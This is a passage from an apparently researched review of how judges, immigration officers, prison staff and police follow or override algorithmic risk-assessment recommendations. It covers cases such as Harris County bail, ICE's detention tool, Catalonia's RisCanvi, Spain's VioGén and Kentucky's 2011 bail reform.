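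Esthappan concludes that judges use scores selectively to justify punishment. The interviews support the claim that judges use scores selectively better than the claim that they do so to punish. Judge Hall described setting a bond for someone the victim wanted in jail, and Judge Garcia described disregarding a high score in a drug case in order to be lenient. Either judge may be harsher overall, but nobody counted their decisions, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure effects on release.

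Elections alone also don't seem to explain the differences between counties. Judges stood for re-election in the South and West, but worries about how the public saw the scores appeared greater in the Northwest and Midwest, where bail reform had become a political fight. In the South, judges seemed more sceptical of the tool because they hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores. This fits Pruss's emphasis on organisation, since a judge's confidence in a score may depend partly on knowing who produced it.

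### What the law and the lawyers add

A judge may also mention a score because a lawyer has just brought it up, as the public defender did in Garcia's courtroom. *Risk Roulette* (Robson, 2024) studied this in New Jersey by observing bail hearings, interviewing prosecutors and defence lawyers, and analysing more than 560 cases. State law requires courts to use the Public Safety Assessment but also to weigh other accounts of the defendant's risk, including those from the lawyers on both sides.

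New Jersey's framework recommends "no release" for some charges regardless of the scores, so its recommendation can conflict with them. Robson found that judges' decisions followed different patterns depending on whether there was such a conflict. Lawyers attacked or defended the tool depending on whether it hurt or helped their case. Some challenged its inputs or arithmetic, while others argued that the court was using a correct score improperly. In the rare hearings where lawyers did not make these arguments, the expected patterns in judges' decisions appeared less often.

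She calls New Jersey's arrangement "institutional algorithmic aversion" because the scepticism is in the law. A judge there could trust the tool completely and still depart from its recommendation after hearing the other information that the law requires. An interview about personal attitudes might miss this. The comparison with cases in which the lawyers stayed silent is suggestive, but those cases are probably unusual in other ways too.

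### Telling the explanations apart

Threatened expertise, a useless or unseen report, and protection from blame can all produce the same override in a database. They lead to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change:

| Change | Threatened expertise | Useless or unseen report | Protection from blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court trains judges and puts a clear, relevant score at the top of the file | Little extra use, perhaps open resistance | Much more use | More mentions of the score when it supports the ruling |
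| Supervisors start tracking each judge's overrides | More resentment and more workarounds | Little change if the report is still hard to find or use | Fewer overrides, because each one is now easier to criticise |
| Someone released by another judge commits a notorious crime | Little change | Little change | More detention against advice to release |
| No victim or reporter attends the hearing | Little change | Little change | Fewer mentions of the score |

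These predictions are rough, and several causes can operate in the same court. For example, a judge who resents the tool may still cite it when a reporter is present.

The evidence so far fits different explanations in different places. In Pennsylvania, even most of the tool's natural supporters ignored it, which is good evidence that judges found the report useless or never saw it. Brayne and Christin's fieldwork supports the explanation that officials resist tools they see as a threat to their expertise, but a judge's complaint about robots is weak evidence for this on its own. Pruss heard several such complaints from judges who had more practical reasons for ignoring the tool.

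Protection from blame better explains why judges mention scores in public than why they leave them unread. Evidence from outside the interviews also supports this explanation. Esthappan cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges more often departed from the scores toward harsher decisions after events such as the arrest of an unrelated released defendant for a violent crime. The arrest reminded judges how a mistake could harm them, without making the defendants then in court more dangerous or the report harder to find. Statistical evidence from Kentucky likewise suggests that a recommendation can reduce the consequences a judge faces for a visible mistake.

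Experiments can isolate the effect of how a report looks. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* describes one in which 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers read invented cases. Each participant was randomly assigned to see the defendant's risk as either a single probability (30, 40 or 50 percent) or a range. Such an experiment is a poor test of the effect of blame, because no real victim or newspaper will object to the answer. Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments*, combine several studies on why judges may not regularly follow bail scores. They note that this question has received less attention than whether the tools promote release without money bail.

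Hearing transcripts, which Esthappan recommends for future work, could test more directly whether judges cite scores selectively. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases with low scores, a judge releases 60 people and mentions the score in 45 of those hearings (75 percent). She detains the other 40 and mentions it in 10 (25 percent). A judge who cites the score only when it suits her could produce these numbers, but so could one who releases people because low scores persuade her and says so.

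Comparing hearings by whether the victim objected would also help. Suppose victims objected to 20 of the 60 releases, and the judge mentioned the score in 18 of those hearings (90 percent) but in only 27 of the other 40 (about 68 percent). The difference suggests that she uses the score as cover when someone is likely to complain. But she may simply explain herself more fully to an upset victim, so the evaluator should also count how often she gives other reasons. If those rise just as much, the score has no special role. The evaluator should also note who raised the score first, to distinguish a judge's own choice to mention it from a reply to a lawyer.

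Interviews work better when they focus on particular cases. Pruss asked judges to describe a case from the past week, and to give one example in which the tool had changed the sentence and one in which it had not. The two regular users could not recall any effect, which was more informative than a general statement that they found the tool helpful would have been. An evaluator could also hand the judge a blank form and ask where the recommendation appears and what it means before asking for an opinion of it. With the court's permission, the evaluator could then pull the files for the cases the judge described and check whether the score, the ruling and the stated reasons match.

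## Counting how often decisions follow the recommendation

Checking a few remembered cases against the files can test a judge's account, but an evaluator has to count decisions to learn how a court treats thousands of recommendations a year. The agreement rate is the share of decisions that follow the recommendation, counting only decisions that came with one. The override rate is the remainder, so a court with 85 percent agreement has 15 percent overrides. A clerk can calculate either rate from two columns of a database, but neither measures how much the recommendations influenced the decisions.

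### Agreement without any advice

Suppose a tool recommends release for 800 of 1,000 defendants and detention for the other 200. A judge who never sees these recommendations releases 750 people. If her decisions are unrelated to the recommendations, she releases three-quarters of each group:

| | Judge releases | Judge detains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 600 | 200 | 800 |
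| Tool recommends detention | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

She matches the tool in 650 cases, or 65 percent (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65), simply because release is both her usual decision and the tool's usual recommendation.

A real judge would probably match the recommendation more often than that, because she reads much of the criminal record that goes into the score. With these totals, agreement could range from 55 to 95 percent, depending on which 250 people she detains.

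The standard statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement above the chance level by the maximum possible agreement above that level. If a judge agreed with the recommendation in 85 percent of cases and chance alone would produce 65 percent agreement, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. Kappa does not correct for agreement that arises because the judge and the algorithm both use the defendant's criminal record.

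The right comparison is with judges who decide similar cases without seeing the recommendation. If their decisions match it 85 percent of the time, and those of judges who see it match 88 percent of the time, the recommendation changed at least 30 decisions in every 1,000. The number may be higher if some judges moved away from the recommendation while others moved toward it.

The randomised trial in Dane County, described in A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*, allows this kind of comparison. Judges who saw the tool followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, but their review doesn't give the rate of agreement for judges who didn't see it. The tool would have had a large effect on agreement if that rate were 50 percent, and no net effect if it were also 70 percent.

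Judges' decisions can differ widely from a recommendation even before it is introduced. Before Kentucky's 2011 law recommended release without money bail for 90 percent of cases, judges were granting it in 32 percent. Even if all of those releases fell within the group that the law later covered, judges were denying such release to 58 of every 90 people in it. Counting those denials as overrides would give an override rate of at least 64 percent before any recommendations were made.

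### What Harris County counted

The best-known override rate comes from a lawsuit over bail for misdemeanors in Harris County, Texas. Hearing officers there set bail by video link, typically in a minute or two per person. The county's Pretrial Services staff scored defendants on 17 indicators and could recommend a personal bond, which means release with nothing to pay unless the defendant misses court. In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that hearing officers had rejected 66.3 percent of these release recommendations in 2015. The Fifth Circuit repeated the figure in 2018 when it upheld most of the ruling.

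The ruling also gives the numbers behind the total:

| Staff recommendation, 2015 | Defendants | Personal bond denied |
|---|---|---|
| Release with standard conditions | 9,388 | 56.3% |
| Release with extra supervision | 4,816 | 84.8% |
| No recommendation | 11,935 | 96.9% |
| Detain | 4,716 | 97.1% |

Hearing officers followed a "detain" recommendation 97.1 percent of the time, but they denied a personal bond almost as often when staff recommended nothing. The high agreement rate is therefore not evidence that the recommendation affected their decisions, though it may have, since the two groups of defendants differed. Denial was much less common for people with a standard release recommendation, but staff may have either persuaded the officers or picked out defendants whom the officers would have released anyway.

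The 66 percent figure also depends on what counts as a departure. If Harris County counted money bail as release, as Virginia's database does, almost none of its rejections would count as departures, because hearing officers who denied a personal bond almost always set an amount that would free the defendant if paid. Many people could not pay, and 40.3 percent of those arrested for misdemeanors that year stayed in jail until their cases ended. Even a personal bond did not guarantee prompt release, since 798 defendants who were granted one stayed in jail until they posted money bail or their cases ended. An evaluator should record the recommendation, the ruling and what happened to the defendant separately.

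The figure also does not measure departures from the score itself. The tool added a point for having no car and another for having no landline phone. The head of Pretrial Services testified that when these signs of poverty had raised a score, staff would normally recommend a personal bond anyway. A hearing officer who rejected that recommendation might have been following the score.

Hearing officers instead followed a bail schedule, a list of amounts set by charge and criminal history. The plaintiffs' expert found that they kept to the scheduled amount in 88.9 percent of misdemeanor cases, and the county's expert put the figure at 80.7 percent. The District Court concluded that they treated the schedule as close to binding. An override rate for the risk tool would not show that hearing officers resisted its recommendations largely by deferring to the schedule.

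Harris County has since changed its system under a 2019 settlement. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now leave on unsecured bail without waiting for a hearing, according to the ODonnell Monitor (2026). Hearing officers still decide cases that may involve a risk to public safety, such as repeat drunk driving and family violence. An override rate calculated today would cover a much harder group of cases, so a high rate would not show that the reform had failed.

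### Splitting overrides by direction, risk and judge

An override can be harsher or more lenient than the advice, and a single rate adds the two together. Suppose three judges each decide 100 cases, with 80 recommendations to release and 20 to detain:

| | Detained against advice (of 80) | Released against advice (of 20) | Override rate | People released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 15 | 0 | 15% | 65 |
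| Judge B | 12 | 3 | 15% | 71 |
| Judge C | 5 | 10 | 15% | 85 |

All three judges would meet an 85 percent agreement guideline like the one Virginia sets for its pretrial agencies. Yet Judge A rejects only recommendations to release, while Judge C rejects half of the recommendations to detain.

Overrides in each direction need to be divided by the number of recommendations that could have been overridden in that direction. Judge B rejected 15 percent of the recommendations to release and 15 percent of the recommendations to detain. The counts alone look one-sided, with four times as many harsh overrides as lenient ones, because Judge B received four times as many recommendations to release as to detain.

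Harris County's pattern really was one-sided. If one combines its release and detain recommendations, the override rate comes to about 50 percent, as though hearing officers had ignored the advice and tossed a coin. But roughly 9,400 of those overrides denied a personal bond, and fewer than 140 granted one. (These counts are approximate because the court calculated its percentages from cases, and some defendants had more than one.)

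Splitting the count by risk level matters because the mix of cases can change the total even when nobody's behavior changes. Hearing officers rejected 56 percent of standard release recommendations and 85 percent of those with extra supervision. If staff had made equal numbers of each, the combined rate would have been about 71 percent instead of 66. The split can also suggest why a judge overrides recommendations. If her harsh overrides cluster just below the cutoff for detention, she may simply prefer a slightly stricter cutoff. Harsh overrides of the lowest scores need another explanation, such as a serious charge that the score doesn't reflect.

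A court-wide average can hide one judge who follows every recommendation and another who rejects most of them. Comparing judges is fair only if they hear similar cases, as they roughly would under random assignment. Each judge must also have decided enough cases. A judge whose long-run override rate is 15 percent could easily record a rate from 8 to 22 percent in 100 cases by chance, and splitting those cases by direction and risk level leaves even fewer in each group.

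### What judges say about their own rates

Asking judges how often they agree with a tool takes less work than counting how often their decisions follow its recommendations. *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, Federal Probation, 2019) reports a web survey covering 30 jurisdictions that used the Public Safety Assessment. Of the 42 judges included, 63 percent said they "often" agreed with the recommendation, 37 percent said "sometimes", and none said "always".

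A higher share, 79 percent, said that the tool "always" or "often" informed their decisions. That share may include judges who did not usually follow the tool's recommendations, because a judge who considers every score and still detains the defendant could truthfully answer "always".

The survey used a convenience sample. The foundation that funded the tool supplied the first contacts and sent the final reminder, so judges who were comfortable with the tool may have been more likely to respond. "Often" is also vague, since it could mean 55 percent of cases to one judge and 90 percent to another.

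The reported results also did not separate harsh departures from lenient ones. The prosecutors' answers suggest that this distinction matters. Nearly half said they would mention the tool in court if it recommended detention, but rarely or never did so if it recommended release.

Comparing the judges' 63 percent with Harris County's 66 percent doesn't show that judges fail to do what they say, because the survey asked about a different tool and its answers were not matched to court records. The Harris County testimony is better evidence, because the officials who described their habits also had their rulings counted. Chief Hearing Officer Blanca Villagomez testified that she did not and could not keep track of how often she rejected a recommendation. Another hearing officer, Eric Hagstette, said he raised and lowered bail about equally often: "I knock them down and I raise them up". The plaintiffs'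 expert found that when hearing officers as a group changed the scheduled amount, they raised it about 67 percent of the time, though Hagstette's description of his own rulings may have been accurate.

Both also testified that they discounted high scores that reflected poverty. Yet people rated high risk received only 2.9 percent of the personal bonds granted in 2015. The District Court accepted that hearing officers considered the legal factors "in some way", but it gave more weight to the annual statistics than to the officers' impressions of how often things happened.

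DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues conducted interviews at three courts that adopted the Public Safety Assessment early (*The Intuitive-Override Model*, 2021). The judges who supported the tool most strongly tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and they recommended it for younger, less experienced colleagues. If that description is accurate, these judges would have high agreement rates even though the tool rarely changed their minds.

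The article's title uses "override" in nearly the opposite sense from a court database. In the intuitive-override model, which the researchers borrowed from earlier experiments on judges, people first decide by intuition and can then override that intuition by deliberating. If a risk score prompted a judge to check her hunch and she followed the recommendation instead, she would have overridden her intuition, but the database would record agreement. DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret their interviews and did not test it. They had no consistent data on how often decisions matched the recommendations at the three sites, so they couldn't compare the judges' accounts with their rulings.

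### Why override rates can't be ranked

The rates below come from courts and agencies that used different tools and counted different things. The Virginia pretrial entry is a limit on overrides, not a measured rate.

| Setting | What the rate covers | Override rate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris County bail, 2015 | Staff recommendations for a personal bond | 66% | Harsher |
| Harris County bail, 2015 | Staff recommendations to detain | 3% | More lenient |
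| Dane County bail trial | Cases in which the judge saw the tool | 30% | Both combined |
| Virginia sentencing, 2016 | Low-risk offenders eligible for an alternative sentence | 58% | Harsher |
| Virginia pretrial officers | Framework recommendations, counted by agency | No more than 15% allowed | Both combined |
| Kentucky bail, before June 2011 | Cases in which the later rule would have recommended release | At least 64% | Harsher |

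Harris County's hearing officers had both the highest and the lowest measured rates in the table, so neither rate is a good measure of their general resistance to advice. Dane County's 30 percent can't be placed between them without knowing how many of its overrides were harsh. A Virginia judge may not have chosen an alternative sentence because no treatment programme had room. Notes from the state's pretrial officers to the judge don't count toward the limit on those officers.

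The rates also depend on where officials set the cutoff for a recommendation. Albright calculates the cutoff that would have matched judges' existing habits. If Kentucky's legislature had chosen it, the same earlier decisions would have included at most 32 harsh overrides in every 100 cases, instead of at least 58.

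## Recognising when officials approve nearly everything

An override rate close to zero needs explaining, even if nobody can compare it with another court's. Some agencies outside the courts report that their staff accept a tool's rating in at least 95 percent of cases. The staff may be deferring to the tool wholesale, but the tool could also be good, most cases could be easy, or the rules could leave little room to disagree. The strongest evidence comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which changed its tool's advice overnight.

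### A tool that stopped recommending release

ICE officers decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. Like bail judges, they consider flight risk and danger, but they answer to supervisors. Since 2012, software called the Risk Classification Assessment has rated both risks and recommended what to do. Officers and their supervisors accept or override its recommendations. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, put the number of people detained through ICE at more than 350,000 a year.

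The tool could once recommend release, bond (release on payment of money) or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. In a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), an analyst concluded from the tool's records that ICE had removed the bond option around February 2015 and the release option around June 2017.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, dates the second change to June 5, 2017, and measures its effect with a regression discontinuity in time, which compares cases just before and just after a sudden change. ICE had been releasing about 10 percent of people, outright or on bond, and released about 5 percent after the change. The people it arrested in early June were probably much like those it had arrested in late May, so the sudden drop most likely came from the software.

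The tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases, yet officers overrode it only slightly more often than before. If they had been judging each case for themselves, they would have kept releasing about as many people by overriding the tool much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

While the software still recommended release, officers overrode that advice well over half the time, but they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Officials with such a lopsided record probably prefer detention anyway, and that preference alone could produce a high agreement rate. The drop in June 2017 is the evidence that the software also influenced decisions, for about 5 in every 100 people.

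Hausman knows of no setting in which judges almost never overrode a tool's recommendations to detain. In one bail study he cites, judges overrode more than half of them. Harris County's hearing officers came close to ICE's record. They too followed nearly every recommendation to detain and rejected most recommendations to release.

### Changing policy through the settings

ICE had decided to detain more people and carried out that decision by changing its software. Detention without bond became the tool's only substantive recommendation, even for the people it rated lowest risk. This change did not appear in the regulations. The law on discretionary detention still required an individual decision in each case, according to *Disappearance of discretionary detention*, an article on the tool's history. The dates in the court declaration are approximate because the analyst had to infer them from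 the tool's output.

Evans and Koulish, the first researchers to obtain the algorithm, argue that political preferences drove it more than risk did. If officers saw it the same way, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for their behavior. They may have followed the new recommendations because they read them as an instruction from headquarters, without believing that the computer had become better at predicting who would abscond.

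Hausman's design can't settle this because ICE altered the flight-risk scores, removed the release recommendation and cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, all at the same time. An officer who detained someone in June might have believed a higher flight-risk score or followed the recommended action. To separate the two, an evaluator would need cases in which officers saw the new scores with the old recommendations, or the reverse. Kentucky's 2011 reform comes closer because it left the risk scores unchanged.

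### Poland's closed questions

Poland's job centres used an automated profiling system from 2014 to 2019. Critics had complained that clerks had too much discretion and gave the best help to the people who were easiest to place, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. The government presented profiling as a way to standardise clerks' assessments. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and each answer earned 0 to 8 points, according to GISWatch, a review of digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for.

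The interview left clerks little room for judgment even before the score appeared. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes questions that sounded open but had fixed answers. One listed 22 possible obstacles to returning to work, and if a person named an obstacle that wasn't on the list, the clerk had to pick the nearest one. The system put 2 percent of people in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

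Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the profiling algorithm's data were unreliable, that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model, and that they had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. Given these flaws, high agreement between clerks and the algorithm wouldn't have been evidence of a good tool. We can't conclude from these findings that clerks deferred to the algorithm, because they don't establish how often clerks overrode a profile.

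As in the ICE case, the software also changed policy. Polish law had previously named the groups entitled to particular services. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that profiling shifted this selection to a formula that the authorities kept secret. GISWatch counts the campaign against the system as a successful human rights intervention.

### Validators in Catalan prisons

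Catalonia's prisons use the RisCanvi algorithm to help decide on short leave, transfers and parole. In *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, AlgorithmWatch reports that about 750 psychologists, social workers and other staff worked with the tool daily. Professionals interview each prisoner at least every six months and enter the results, and the software returns a risk level of low, medium or high. About 100 of the staff are validators, who check whether the level fits the information.

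Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' risk level matched the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more". This is his estimate, and the article cites no published count to support it. The estimate covers the risk level, not the later decision about leave or parole, and Camps said that a low rating did not guarantee release.

A 2014 government report allows a rough check on whether the tool deserved so much agreement. Its sensitivity was 77 percent, which is the share of reoffenders whom it had rated medium or high. Its specificity was 57 percent, the share of non-reoffenders whom it had rated low. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82 percent of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. These figures fit together if about 11 percent of prisoners reoffended. For 1,000 prisoners, that gives:

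| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high risk | 85 | 383 | 468 | 18% |
| Low risk | 25 | 507 | 532 | 5% |

Four out of five people rated medium or high did not reoffend, and a validator who approved every such rating would have approved theirs too. But people with these ratings reoffended almost four times as often as the others, so a careful validator could reasonably have accepted most of the ratings.

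AlgorithmWatch reported that nobody outside the government had audited RisCanvi in its first eleven years. Two later audits reached different conclusions. One, which the government commissioned in 2023, found "a robust predictive capacity", according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, carried out the other, relying on interviews and public statistics. Its *Automating (In)Justice* concluded that the tool did not meet the required standards of reliability and fairness. It also found that professionals who used RisCanvi often did not fully understand how it worked and that prisoners were unaware of their own ratings.

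Staff who don't understand a score are badly placed to challenge it, and a prisoner would find it hard to appeal. AlgorithmWatch reported that judges treat the prison administration as the author of the decision. The validator's approval can therefore shield the score from scrutiny. By then the tool was in its third version, with new cutoffs meant to reduce false alarms. Martínez Garay (2025) reports in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* that the government-commissioned audit led to proposals to add artificial intelligence.

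### Spanish police can only raise the score

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again after she reports him. A police officer fills in a form, and the software assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time. At the highest, they give her an alarm button, among other measures.

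Most accounts say that officers keep the risk level the computer assigns in 95 percent of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) credits the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also cites a 2014 study. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure a decade later, in an article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). None of these accounts cites a recent published count to support it. The Eticas audit also says in one place that 95 percent of scores stay unaltered and in another that 95 percent of officers don't alter them, which would be a different finding.

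The rules make this rate hard to interpret. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in force since June 30, 2025, allows officers to raise the level but not lower it, and only on evidence that the form doesn't capture. Suppose an officer thinks 40 scores in 1,000 are too low and 100 are too high. She raises the 40 but has to leave the 100 unchanged. The database would show 96 percent agreement, although she disagreed with the tool in 14 percent of cases.

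Officers can change the result without an override. They have up to 72 hours to redo the form, as many times as necessary, before sending the file to the court, and the file includes only the last version. This lets them correct mistakes from a hurried first interview, but it also lets them adjust an answer to change the level, as some of Virginia's pretrial officers did. An evaluator should therefore ask for the earlier versions.

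Raising a level takes police time and staff, because each level carries compulsory protective measures. If an officer can't arrange those measures, the officer has to alert whoever controls the resources and record the problem. A busy unit may therefore have a reason, unrelated to trust in computers, to leave a score unchanged. Eticas also reports, in a statement reposted by the AI Incident Database, that the system produces only as many "extreme" scores as the available resources allow. Eticas had no access to the system's data, but if this is right, officers who defer to the score are also accepting a limit set by resources.

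According to The Star, at least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. Even a very small risk leads to some deaths among hundreds of thousands of women, so these figures don't show that officers should have raised those 55 scores. To judge the officers, an evaluator would need to know what they had learned about each case beyond what was on the form.

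The 2025 rules abolished the lowest level, "not appreciated", partly because serious assaults had sometimes followed that rating. They also require officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main reasons for it, which means she can tell the officer what the form has missed. In Eticas' audit, only 35 percent of women knew their score.

### When the law makes the score binding

In August 2024, Louisiana went further and removed the parole board's choice by barring prisoners with a moderate or high TIGER score from asking it for release. ProPublica reports that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had such scores, though not all were otherwise eligible for parole. By mid-December the board had cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the scores. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically exclude large groups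 of prisoners.

Releases on parole fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The score probably accounts for only part of the drop, because the state also began requiring a unanimous vote and a longer clean disciplinary record.

Board members don't decide these cases, so they can't defer to the score in them. An agreement rate of 100 percent would reflect the law rather than the members' judgment. Before the change, some members already refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, though they were free to grant it. They deferred completely to the score in at least those cases, but an average for the whole board would have hidden this by combining their decisions with those of colleagues who looked mainly at a prisoner's conduct.

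Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that it would clear a backlog of unrealistic applications. ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023. One of TIGER's creators said it was meant to direct counselling and training to the prisoners most likely to reoffend.

Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law might violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishments retroactively. Sonja Starr of the University of Chicago said that courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of the sentence, and that prisoners can't lower their scores through good behavior.

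### A good tool or easy cases

Near-total agreement can be the right result if a tool is accurate and most cases are clear. The best support for this view comes from Catalonia, where Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool used there, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and generally more lenient than prison staff. If he is right, staff who follow it may be making better decisions than they would alone.

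An experiment also supports this. In *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), members of the public, students and professionals predicted whether released prisoners would be back in prison within two years. They were more accurate with a machine learning version of the Catalan tool than without it. But Catalonia's prisons don't use that version, and the participants had no supervisor or prisoner to answer to.

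The same defence doesn't work for ICE. Its tool made different recommendations for similar people before and after June 5, 2017, and much of the officers' behavior changed with them. The cases hadn't suddenly become easier, and the two versions of the tool couldn't both have been right about the people whose recommendation changed.

Where no such change has happened, an evaluator can look for other warning signs:

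- Officials agree as often in borderline cases as in clear ones. In Spain, an evaluator could compare forms with many "not known" answers to forms with few.
- They override less when they are busy. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish officers question the score less as their workload grows.
- A few people make nearly all the overrides, while the rest approve everything.
- Supervisors reverse overrides but never question agreement.
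- Officials can't say what evidence would lead them to depart from the score.

Each sign has innocent explanations. Busy days may bring simpler cases, and the officer who makes most of the overrides may handle the hardest files. Several signs together would justify examining individual decisions more closely.

### Why the courts look different

In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. They cite frequent overrides and research in Virginia that found the tool's influence declined over time. They write that this should ease fears of automation bias.

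Their conclusion is narrower than it may seem. They reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole, overwhelmingly from the United States, and did not search the literature exhaustively. They left out immigration officers, police and job-centre clerks, so the ICE case does not contradict their conclusion.

Frequent overrides rule out wholesale deference but not over-reliance, because a judge who rejects 30 percent of recommendations could still be accepting some that they should reject. Judges also sometimes use scores as shortcuts, as one told Esthappan.

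Independence, time and supervision could each explain why ICE officers and Spanish police depart from a tool less often than many judges do:

| | ICE detention | Catalan prisons | Spanish police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officers and their supervisors | About 100 validators | The officer handling the complaint |
| Time | No figure | Reviews at least every six months | Up to 72 hours for the final form |
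| Who checks | Supervisors, who can overrule a release | Judges, who look to the prison administration | Judges and prosecutors, who receive the result |
| Cost of an override | A supervisor may reverse it | No figure | More compulsory protection to provide |
| Reported override rate | Near zero for detention advice, over half for release advice | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | About 5%, upward only |

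Poland is missing because the evidence here includes no override rate for its clerks, and Louisiana because its law leaves nothing to override.

Hausman suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence might explain their record. That is plausible, but judges also respond to a change in advice, as Albright found Kentucky's did in 2011. Some members of Louisiana's parole board followed the score in every moderate- or high-risk case, though they had no legal duty to do so.

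How much time officials have doesn't distinguish those who approve nearly everything from those who don't, either. Harris County's hearing officers rejected most release recommendations in very short hearings, while Spanish police, who now have up to three days, reportedly change very little. Time could still matter within one agency, since an officer with fewer cases might examine each one more carefully.

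The evidence for supervision is more direct, because ICE supervisors overruled more releases after the software changed. An officer who expects a reversal has little reason to order a release. But supervision can also lead officers to hide their disagreement in notes and adjusted answers, as some pretrial officers in Virginia did.

Fear of blame could explain the pattern at ICE, where a released person may commit a notorious crime that officers are blamed for, but it fits Spain badly. Spanish officers who feared blame for a killing should raise scores often, and reportedly they rarely do. One conjecture is that the computer's score shields them from blame if something goes wrong, and another is that they lack the staff to provide more protection.

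Comparing agencies can't show whether supervision makes officers defer to a tool, because agencies also differ in their tools, laws and staff. A better test would keep the tool the same and change only the supervision within a single agency. ICE, for example, could let officers in randomly chosen offices release people without a supervisor's approval. If those officers began to override more detention recommendations, supervision would explain at least part of their deference.

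## Testing whether the recommendation changed decisions: bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform changed the recommendation judges received but not the risk assessment tool behind it. House Bill 463, which took effect on June 8, made release without money bail the presumptive default for defendants rated low or moderate risk.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which until then had been optional. Kentucky's jails and prisons had been filling for a decade, and legislators hoped to save money by holding fewer low-risk people.

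Nobody can observe what the same judges would have done with the same defendants without the recommendation, so studies need a comparison. One study of Kentucky used decisions from before the reform, and another used decisions about high-risk defendants, for whom the law set no recommendation. Their results look contradictory at first.

### Release rose by four points

Albright credits the law professor Megan Stevenson with the first study of the reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Stevenson used an event study, which tracks an outcome over time to see whether it changes when the reform takes effect. In a later summary, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen to 100 percent if judges had followed every recommendation.

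The four points are an estimate of the reform's effect. The other 33 are the gap between what judges did and what the legislature intended, and that gap doesn't show that judges ignored the advice. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the median judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of these defendants, overriding the default about two-thirds of the time.

An event study may not separate the effect of a recommendation from the effects of anything else that changed on the same date. House Bill 463 was about 150 pages long, and one provision directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. That could lower a judge's release rate even if she became more lenient. Suppose she sees 100 people and releases all 20 who face minor charges and 40 of the other 80, for a rate of 60 percent. After the reform, the 20 minor cases never reach her, and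 she releases 44 of the remaining 80, or 55 percent.

*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) reports that Stevenson also concluded that missed court dates and pretrial crime both increased. Some increase is likely whenever a court releases more people, since people in jail can't miss court. The increases don't show that judges chose the wrong people to release, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

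### Using the defendants the law left out

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 18, 2011, and June 30, 2013. Kentucky adjusted its formula on the first date and replaced the tool after the second, so a given score meant the same thing throughout. Albright excluded every offence covered by the citation rule. The outcome was "lenient bail", meaning the judge did not require money.

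The first method, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group. The evaluator measures how much the rate of lenient bail rose for low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts any rise for high-risk defendants. If crowded jails had led judges to raise the rate by 5 percentage points for everyone that summer, the subtraction would remove that increase.

This works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Albright's monthly estimates show no sign that the groups were diverging before June. That is reassuring, but the pre-June data cover fewer than three months.

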